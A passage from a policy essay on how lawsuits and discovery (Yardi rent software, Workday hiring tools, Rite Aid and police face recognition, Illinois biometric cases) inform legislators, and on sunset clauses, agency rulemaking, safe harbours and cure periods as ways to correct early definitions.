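|---|---|---|
| Rents a landlord enters | The landlord, under its software licence | No, according to the judge |
| Rents at comparable buildings | Yardi's databases, partly filled by phone calls | Yes, if the other landlord chose that building for comparison |
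| Nationwide weights | Combined data from Yardi's system | Yes, through an optional vacancy forecast |

The complaint had already mentioned "blind shoppers" who called competing managers to check rents, but as a supplement to the private data that landlords supplied. Discovery showed that the calls were a main way competitors' rents reached the program. Yardi told its callers not to say that they worked for the company or were preparing a survey. The callers collected occupancy data as well as prices, according to *New Ruling Clarifies Algorithmic Price-Fixing Antitrust Risk* (Cross, 2026).

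The renters replied that Revenue IQ did use one customer's prices to advise another, because Yardi's surveyors could call a landlord who was also a Yardi customer. That landlord's rent could then enter a competitor's recommendation as a comparable or through the vacancy forecast. The renters also objected to Yardi calling this information public, and Judge Markman agreed that a rent can be public and commercially sensitive at the same time. But the claims required an agreement to share the information, and Yardi's disguised phone calls were not an agreement.

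The nationwide weights, used in an optional forecast of how many apartments in a building will be available in 30 days, are harder to dismiss. The forecast starts with the building's own records and adjusts them for seasonal patterns across the country. In an invented example, a building's records point to 20 vacancies, the national pattern adds 10% in July, and the forecast is 22. Nobody could work out a competitor's rent from that 10%. But the national pattern draws on many kinds of data, including prices, which the order describes only as aggregated system data. So the answer to the agreed question was clearly no for calculations using another landlord's entered rents, but less clear for training.

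Markman saw no agreement in the training, so he did not need to decide how much of it is acceptable, but a legislature would. The Justice Department's decree with RealPage lets models reflect differences between states but not between smaller areas. Yardi's weights are coarser than that, so by the department's reasoning they would probably be harmless.

This evidence came too late for Berkeley, whose council had repeated the allegations against Yardi in its findings seven months before the ruling. But the council might have obtained it without a lawsuit by asking Yardi to show its code to an independent expert. Yardi wanted people to know what its code did, and Inside Class Actions suggests that other sellers could defend themselves in the same way. RealPage had much less reason to agree to such a review, so legislators would have needed some way to compel it.

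### Workday's billion rejections

In 2025, Workday's lawyers argued in *Mobley* against notifying older applicants about the suit because the group would be too large. They wrote that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" since September 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, or roughly 240 million a year. Workday disclosed the figure voluntarily in a legal brief because it helped the company's argument at that stage.

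The 1.1 billion rejections reflect how much hiring passes through Workday's platform, not how many people its AI scored. One person can submit hundreds of applications, and by Workday's account only about 18% of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled a challenged feature. If the same share applied to all the rejections, AI features would have been available for about 200 million of them. The real number could be very different, since the declarations are not a random sample and employers differ in size.

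Workday also had to answer written questions under oath, known as interrogatories. It swore that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" an applicant's likelihood of success. Judge Lin compared this with Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations," and with Workday's sworn description of how Candidate Skills Match grades applicants. Legislators often learn about products from company witnesses and marketing, which here would have contradicted each other and been less informative than the description of the grading feature.

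The parties are still fighting over evidence that could show whether the software discriminates. Workday tests its products for bias and says so in a published "AI Fact Sheet." The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the right to keep the results secret by advertising the tests. Magistrate Judge Beeler disagreed, ruling in May 2026 that the data was privileged. She relied on the lawyers' role in curating the data, the tests' legal purpose, and the fact that Workday had not given the data to a regulator, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

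The plaintiffs also could not get applicants' records from Workday. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Beeler ruled that Workday did not control the data because its contracts provide that each employer owns its own. The contracts allow Workday to release data under a court order. Lin had relied on that exception in 2025 when she thought Workday could help notify applicants, but Beeler held that it did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs have to ask the employers instead, and some employers told them to ask Workday.

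The plaintiffs' own lawyers made the problem worse. Workday gave them its customer list on October 7, 2025, but by mid-January they had not sent any subpoenas to employers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). They also seem not to have downloaded some of Workday's documents for months.

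Beeler ordered Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports and the further workforce records that federal contractors have had to keep for a Labor Department office. Large employers file EEO-1 reports with the government, listing their staff by race and sex. Workday hires with the same AI tools it sells, so Beeler thought the documents could show whether the company knew about disparities.

A single ruling denied the plaintiffs access to tests that Workday had arranged through its lawyers but gave them access to records connected with government requirements. This contrast matters to legislators because a company will find it much harder to claim privilege over test results that a statute requires it to file with an agency. Without such a statute, more testing may not produce more public knowledge. Labor and Employment Law Insights advises employers to audit their AI systems thoroughly, and Maatman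 and colleagues advise them to put lawyers in charge of the tests so that the results stay privileged.

### Police records and the Rite Aid investigation

Discovery added least where the police were the users, because public-records laws apply to police departments but not to software companies. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a Georgetown Law report based on records requests to more than 100 police departments, estimated that half of American adults were in a face recognition network used by law enforcement. It was published three years before San Francisco's ban.

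The mistakes behind Robert Williams's arrest were also public before he sued. In June 2020 the New York Times reported that the person who picked him out of a photo lineup had not seen the theft, only the shop's security video. That month Detroit's police chief told a public meeting that the software, used alone, would fail to identify the right person at least 95% of the time. So when Virginia's legislators wrote their 2022 law, they had a detailed account of how a lineup can turn a false match into an arrest. They left the gap open anyway, and more discovery would probably not have changed that.

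The *Williams* settlement requires an audit of past arrests, which may still reveal something that reporters could not because it covers cases in which nobody sued.

Private companies' use of face recognition is much harder to see. In July 2020 Reuters reported that Rite Aid had installed it in hundreds of stores, and the company said it had turned the system off. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel documents and testimony, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, many of them from blurry images taken by security cameras or employees' phones. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts about one person, from over 130 stores in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited all of those stores in that time, so most of the alerts must have been wrong.

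Reporters had shown that the system existed, but only the company's records could show how badly it worked. A legislator deciding whether to regulate face recognition in shops would have needed those records well before December 2023. Because Rite Aid settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

### When the missing evidence is a consent form

Suits under the Illinois biometric act usually depend on a missing consent form. Lawyers need discovery to find out how many workers used a fingerprint scanner and for how long, but they don't need to show that anyone misused a fingerprint.

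Discovery mattered more when the parties disagreed about what a system did. In the Facebook case, the company argued that its software did not scan "face geometry" because it learned which patterns of pixels were useful and did not measure features such as the distance between the eyes. The plaintiffs' expert disagreed. In 2018 the judge found the dispute too close to decide on summary judgment and left it for a jury, but Facebook settled before trial. Legislators would have learned from a verdict whether their 2008 wording fit a modern face recognition system.

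Discovery also contributed little to White Castle's $17 billion estimate, the best-known number behind the 2024 limit on damages. White Castle and Workday both cited how large their cases could become as a reason for a court to rule for them. Such figures can be useful, but the company has an incentive to make them as large as possible, and the other side may have no reason to challenge them.

### Protective orders and settlements

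Federal judges can issue a protective order to keep trade secrets a company hands over in discovery from becoming public. The parties usually agree on the terms, mark documents as confidential and share them only with lawyers, experts and the court. The federal court hearing *Mobley* publishes a model order for highly sensitive material. It lets a company show its source code on a secured computer with no internet access, in a locked room, with limits on printing. Such orders usually also require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential documents when the case ends.

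Confidential evidence is most likely to become public when a party relies on it in an important motion. The Ninth Circuit requires "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion closely related to the merits. A summary judgment ruling can therefore give legislators a lot of information, as Markman's did, even though the source code remained secret. If the parties settle first, most of the documents are never publicly filed. The renters who sued RealPage spent years gathering evidence, and legislators will probably see only the parts filed in court.

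Federal antitrust settlements are a partial exception because the Tunney Act requires the Justice Department to explain them publicly. In the RealPage case, the department posted the complaint, the proposed judgment and the competitive impact statement on its website. The impact statement is more useful than the complaint to people drafting laws because it gives the reason for each restriction. States could require their attorneys general to publish something similar whenever they settle a case about software. Most private settlements have no comparable requirement.

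Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard. A state could adopt a similar rule for software that affects housing or jobs, but companies would then fight harder over every document, because they often agree to hand over source code only under a protective order. A narrower rule would let plaintiffs share confidential evidence with a regulator bound by the same secrecy. The regulator could then use the evidence to write regulations without revealing the code to competitors.

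### Could legislators have learned the same things sooner?

Legal scholars have made a strong case for lawsuits as a source of information. In *When All Else Fails* (2007), Wendy Wagner argued that companies know far more than regulators about the risks of their products and have little reason to share what they know. Plaintiffs' lawyers have the legal power and the financial incentive to extract it. Diego Zambrano's *Discovery as Regulation* (2020) compares discovery to the subpoenas that agencies use. He argues that when Congress relies on private suits to enforce a statute, judges should see discovery as part of how the government regulates.

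Hiring software fits this argument fairly well. The EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup concerned software that allegedly applied fixed age limits rather than grading applicants. Workday's sworn description of how its software grades applicants came from *Mobley*. But private lawyers can also be short of money or slow, as the *Mobley* team was. Rent software fits less well, since the department had gathered its evidence before it sued.

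Government bodies have other ways to compel the same facts, and some have been faster than the lawsuits.

| Method | Example | Began | First public findings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency study | FTC on surveillance pricing | July 2024 | January 2025 | 6 |
| Legislative inquiry | US Senate on Medicare insurers | May 2023 | October 2024 | 17 |
| Private suit | *Mach v. Yardi* | February 2024 | October 2025 | 20 |
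| Government investigation | Justice Department on RealPage | By November 2022 | August 2024 | About 21 |
| Private suit | *Mobley*, on whether the software discriminates | February 2023 | None yet | More than 45 |

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to report on their practices, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In July 2024 the FTC sent orders to eight companies about surveillance pricing, which means using personal data to set a price for a particular customer. Six months later its staff reported that such tools could use details as small as a shopper's mouse movements, and that the companies involved had at least 250 clients. But the law protects the companies' confidential information, so the staff illustrated their findings with hypothetical examples, and legislators could not tell from the report which shops had used the tools in these ways.

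Legislatures can investigate for themselves. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected more than 280,000 pages of documents from three Medicare insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. The figures do not prove that automation caused the increase, but they showed Congress how large the problem was and at which company.

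A committee can publish what it finds, and it may be able to obtain documents that a plaintiff cannot. Congressional committees have long maintained that they need not honour attorney-client privilege, although the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that recipients of congressional subpoenas keep that privilege. These investigations need a large staff and a majority willing to go to court if the company refuses. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so a state would often do better to give its attorney general or an agency the power to demand reports.

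Mandated audits avoid the need to investigate each company separately. New York City's law was meant to produce public figures on race and sex for every covered tool, without a plaintiff or a subpoena, although few employers have posted them. But an audit measures only what the statute requires, and nobody would have designed one in advance that checked whether Yardi's staff pretended to be renters. Investigators have to be able to follow the evidence to answer open questions like that.

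A state that wanted to know whether hiring software disadvantages older applicants could combine the two approaches. It could require sellers to test for age as well as race and sex, file the results with an agency, and keep the scores and configuration settings that produced them. The agency could demand more information when a result looked wrong. To fill the gap in age data, the state could let employers collect birth years separately from applications, for testing only.

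## When did early definitions turn out wrong?

Better evidence would have prevented some, but not all, of the mistakes in the early laws on these four technologies. The laws' definitions went wrong in four ways, and earlier litigation would have helped with some much more than others.

### Four kinds of error

The Illinois biometric act regulates companies that possess, capture or collect biometric data, but it defines none of those words. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), customers who unlocked their devices with a face or fingerprint argued that Apple needed their written consent. According to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), a state appeals court used dictionary definitions, taking "possession" to mean control and "capture" to mean recording in a permanent file. The court concluded that Apple had neither possessed nor captured the data, because it stayed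 on the customers' own devices, where they could delete it.

The drafters could have learned from earlier cases how courts might read "aggrieved," the term at issue in *Rosenbach*, because it already had an ordinary legal meaning. Those cases could hardly have helped them with "possession," because few people in 2008 carried a phone that recognised its owner, and judges therefore had little reason to ask who possesses data that never leaves the phone.

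Other definitions are so broad that they cover harmless uses or protected speech. New York's rent-software law could apply to a landlord who asks a chatbot about public listings, and a judge has blocked part of it. Legislators had fair warning from the Supreme Court's decision on prescribing records, which was 14 years old when they passed the law. But San Francisco would not have learned from a lawsuit that its face recognition ban covered employees' phones, because nobody would sue over them. City staff found the problem by taking stock of the technology their agencies already owned, Techdirt reported, and they could have done so before the vote.

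A definition can also be so narrow that companies can avoid it, as employers in New York City can by giving a software score no more weight than an interview. Lawsuits are good at exposing this kind of error because defendants have to explain why the law does not reach them. Workday, for example, claims that it does not recommend applicants, although it grades them from "strong" to "low," so drafters should not rely on the word "recommend." Courts gave much less guidance on how heavily a score must count. Older civil-rights law forbids a discriminatory practice whatever its weight in the decision, so judges rarely had to set a threshold.

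The last kind of error is the wrong unit of violation, such as the Illinois act's damages for every scan. Illinois legislators had a warning in a 2003 federal law that forbade shops to print a payment card's expiry date on a receipt. It let customers claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a loss, and customers filed hundreds of suits. On June 3, 2008, four days after the Illinois House passed the biometric act, a federal correction took effect that protected shops whose only mistake had been to print the date. The federal law also described damages as a sum owed to each customer, and Illinois could have copied that wording.

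The antitrust cases do not show cities that regulate rent software how to count violations. Antitrust damages depend on how much tenants overpaid, so a judge does not have to decide whether a landlord who used banned software on 200 apartments for a year broke the law once, 200 times or 2,400 times.

### Failures that better wording would not fix

A definition is at fault if a competent official who applied it as written would still miss the problem. If the official would catch it, the fault is in enforcement. New York City's hiring law has both problems. An employer that keeps its software score at 40 points out of 100 is using a gap in the definition. Enforcement failed when city staff missed potential problems that the state Comptroller found. Those were at companies that had posted audits, so the companies had already accepted that the law covered them.

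Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the city did little to inform employers about the law. New Orleans also had an enforcement problem, since police did not follow its clear limits on face recognition.

Legislators can fix a bad definition with a short amendment, but fixing weak enforcement takes staff, money or a private right of action. If they mistake an enforcement failure for a bad definition, they may rewrite a clause that was working and leave enforcement weak.

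### Letting an agency update the definition

Legislators can give an agency the power to fill in or extend a definition by regulation. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and adopts a final rule without another vote in the legislature.

Children's online privacy law shows that letting an agency extend a statute's definitions can work well. The 1998 federal statute listed kinds of personal information, such as names and addresses, and let the Federal Trade Commission add other identifiers that would allow someone to contact a particular person. The commission added photographs, voice recordings, location data and tracking cookies in rules that took effect in 2013, and biometric identifiers in 2025. Illinois gave no agency the power to extend its list of biometric identifiers, so only the legislature can change it.

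But an agency can also introduce a definitional error, as New York City's consumer department did when it narrowed the phrase "substantially assist." Agencies can be slow to issue rules, too. Illinois employers have had to tell workers about their use of AI since January 2026, but the statute left the timing and content of the notice to the state's human rights department. Cunningham and Witt report that, as of June, the department had postponed its rules.

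San Francisco puts an unusual limit on this power. The Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), which also made the exception for phones, lets the City Administrator adopt standards to help departments follow the surveillance law. A standard lapses once someone introduces an ordinance that refers to it and would address the same subject. This protects the supervisors' authority, but one of them could apparently end a useful standard with a proposal that never passes.

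### Do expiry dates and reviews lead to revision?

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. In many US states, reviewers first recommend whether to let the law or board expire, continue it with changes or keep it as it is, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015). A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to evaluate the law, which stays in force whatever the result.

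The research gives much more support to the idea that expiry dates end laws than to the idea that they improve them. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reported that temporary laws grew from 3.49% of the legislation passed by Israel's first parliament to 15.41% of that passed by its nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study did expire, contrary to the common belief that legislators renew them automatically. But the study found a large gap between how Israel's parliament used temporary laws and the theory that they are a way to experiment and learn.

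American studies mostly ask whether sunset clauses shrink government. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compared all fifty states, found that they were the most effective way to reduce regulation. A newer study by Jones and Quandt used state data from 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises that study's main lesson, which is that expiry dates work when legislators believe the law will lapse and otherwise become symbolic. Both institutes favour smaller government, and a state with fewer rules does not necessarily have better definitions. Virginia's face recognition law lapsed on schedule, but lawmakers had learned almost nothing from it.

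Evidence on review clauses comes mainly from outside the United States. *The impact of ex-post legislative evaluations* (Knap, van Gameren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 publications on what happens after a law is evaluated.

| Place | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | Recommendations from four evaluations | 11% carried out |
| United Kingdom | Recommendations that called for amendments | 20% carried out, fully or partly |
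| Netherlands | 35 evaluations of laws | More than half led to amendments, mostly marginal |
| European Union | 32 legislative proposals | 27 drew on an evaluation |

The European figure shows that proposals usually rest on an evaluation, but not how often evaluations lead to proposals, so it is less impressive than it looks. In *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese point out that the European Commission has a reason to avoid evaluations, because they might lead to changes or repeals it does not want. They found that its coverage was patchy and that it mostly carried out evaluations where a law required them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that a quarter of EU member states lack basic tools for managing their existing regulations.

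The Dutch result is encouraging because the amendments mostly clarified and refined the text, which is the kind of repair a bad definition needs. Critics call those amendments marginal, but San Francisco's exception for phones would also count as marginal. So might the Illinois amendment of 2024, which changed only a few sentences but reduced some employers' possible damages by billions of dollars. None of these studies focuses on technology laws, where definitions may go out of date faster.

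### Delays and study commissions

A delayed effective date gives people time to find errors before a law binds anyone. The delay helps most with errors a careful reader can see, such as Berkeley's failure to exempt public data. It reveals little about how a definition works in practice, and Colorado learned nothing about that from postponing its AI Act.

A state can learn more if its rules take effect after other states' rules. Connecticut's new rules on hiring software take effect on October 1, 2027, nine months after Colorado's, so Connecticut officials should see how Colorado employers interpret similar notice duties. But they may see little enforcement if xAI's lawsuit stays paused.

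Legislators can also hand a hard question to a study commission. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy act left government use of biometrics to a committee, but the section that created the committee expired on January 1, 2009, less than three months after the act took effect. The act still doesn't cover public agencies. Colorado's working group had much more influence, and its draft developed into the 2026 law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Unlike Illinois's committee, the group had a deadline that mattered to everyone involved, because Colorado's earlier act would have taken effect in June if legislators had done nothing.

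### Safe harbours and cure periods

Safe harbours and cure periods reduce the harm an unclear definition does to companies that try to comply. A safe harbour protects a company that has taken specified steps. Baker McKenzie notes that Colorado's 2024 act offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Legislators later dropped the defence, along with the duty to prevent discrimination.

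A safe harbour depends on someone checking that companies take the steps it requires. Under the children's privacy law, a website can join an industry program that the Federal Trade Commission has approved, and the commission then generally treats the website as complying. In 2021 the commission removed a program from its list for the first time, after staff questioned how well the program monitored its members.

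A cure period gives a company time to fix a violation before anyone can penalise it. San Francisco allows its departments 30 days before a person can sue over surveillance technology. Colorado's new act generally allows 60 days, but only until 2030, and the attorney general can skip the period if a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026).

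California's experience suggests that many companies respond when notified of a problem. In July 2021 the state's attorney general reported that 75% of the businesses notified under its consumer privacy act had fixed the problem within 30 days. The act no longer guarantees businesses 30 days to do so.

A cure period works much better for a missing notice than for a wrongful rejection or arrest, because a later correction does not undo those harms. Cure periods also prevent lawsuits that would have clarified the law. If every company changes its practice within 60 days, no judge has to decide what "materially influences" means.

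### When a court asks the legislature to act

Judges sometimes suggest that legislators clarify a statute, as the Illinois Supreme Court did with the damages clause in *Cothron*. Illinois law requires the Legislative Reference Bureau to send legislators an annual summary of rulings that affect the meaning of state statutes. The December 2023 report covered *Cothron*, including the court's suggestion, and the legislature changed the clause eight months later. Businesses facing huge damages also had reason to press for the change, so the report may have made little difference.

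Other states could copy this system cheaply and improve it by including settlements and dismissals, since most suits over software end without a ruling on the merits. A summary of RealPage's decree would have been more useful to drafters than many appellate decisions.

A correction can also leave a gap. One more sentence in the Illinois amendment would probably have prevented the dispute over whether it covered pending suits.

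### What easy correction costs

A law that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken. In the earlier worked example, the value of acting first was 200 + 96r when a court answers after four years, where r is the chance that legislators repeal a mistaken rule. That formula left out the chance, s, that they repeal a good one. A good rule gains 60 a year for the remaining six years, and the rule is good with probability 0.6, so the expected loss is 216s. Including this loss, the value of acting first is 200 + 96r − 216s.

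Suppose an expiry date raises r from 0.2 to 0.8 but also raises s from 0 to 0.3. Repealing more mistaken rules adds 57.6, but losing more good ones subtracts 64.8, so the expiry date would do slightly more harm than good. Legislators should therefore ask whether a device helps them tell good rules from bad ones, not just whether it makes repeal easier.

Companies that started building risk programs for Colorado's 2024 act spent money preparing for duties that never applied, while those that waited avoided the expense. If that happens often, companies will have good reason to wait whenever a new law passes, and compliance will be poor even when a law lasts.

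Each new decision also brings another round of lobbying. American copyright law forbids people to break digital locks, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, which expire unless someone asks for them again. In 2012 the Librarian let the exemption for unlocking newly bought phones lapse, and Congress had to restore it in 2014. The Copyright Office has since simplified renewals that nobody opposes. Companies can more easily afford to take part each time than tenants or job applicants can. Officials also use reviews for their own purposes. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* describes them as a pawn in a bigger contest between legislatures and governors. Knap and colleagues found that politicians promise an evaluation to win votes for a doubtful bill, or order one to take an issue off the agenda.

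Delay can leave people without protection. Colorado's original duties were due to start in February 2026. Their weaker replacement starts in January 2027, so applicants will have waited 11 months longer.

### Rules and lawsuits that inform each other

Some designs use a rule to produce evidence for lawsuits, and others use a lawsuit to improve a rule. Four of these designs suit some of the four fields better than others.

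| Design | Rent software | Biometric privacy | Police face recognition | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep records and give notice | Strong | Already in the consent rules | Strong if defendants get the records | Strong |
| Credit in court for testing | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Temporary rule with compulsory reports | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Extending settlement terms to everyone | Strong | Weak | Strong | Nothing to extend yet |

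A duty to keep records and give notice is the most widely useful rule. For rent software, the record would show which version a landlord used and when. For police, it would be the report on a face recognition match, which the department should have to give to both the defendant and the judge. In biometric privacy, the consent form already serves as the record.

Connecticut gives employers mild credit for testing. Cunningham and Witt explain that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim there, but a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Employers therefore have a reason to test, and an employer that relied on its results in court would probably struggle to keep related tests privileged. Employers with bad results would keep quiet, so the state would still need to require reporting. Tests help less with police software, because even an accurate tool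 can put a lookalike in a lineup. They help least with rent software, where the law may depend on whether landlords agreed to pool data, and with biometrics, where the usual violation is a missing form.

A temporary rule works as an experiment only if it produces data before it expires, which Virginia's did not. A temporary rule on hiring software should produce more, because many employers already use the software and each makes many decisions with it. A state could let a rule lapse only after an agency had published its findings, so that companies could not outlast the rule by withholding information. For rent software, reports could track rents and vacancies, although landlords who do not use the software may respond to those who do.

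Legislators could also authorise an agency to turn the terms of a settlement into a regulation for a whole industry, after public comment. RealPage's decree and Detroit's police directives are detailed enough to adapt in this way, but most biometric settlements are about money, and *Mobley* has not settled. Public comment would matter because a defendant might welcome a rule that applies to its rivals the terms it already meets. Complying with a rule copied from RealPage's decree, for example, could cost rivals much more than it costs RealPage. Yardi, which had no part in negotiating the decree, would need a chance to object before its terms became law.
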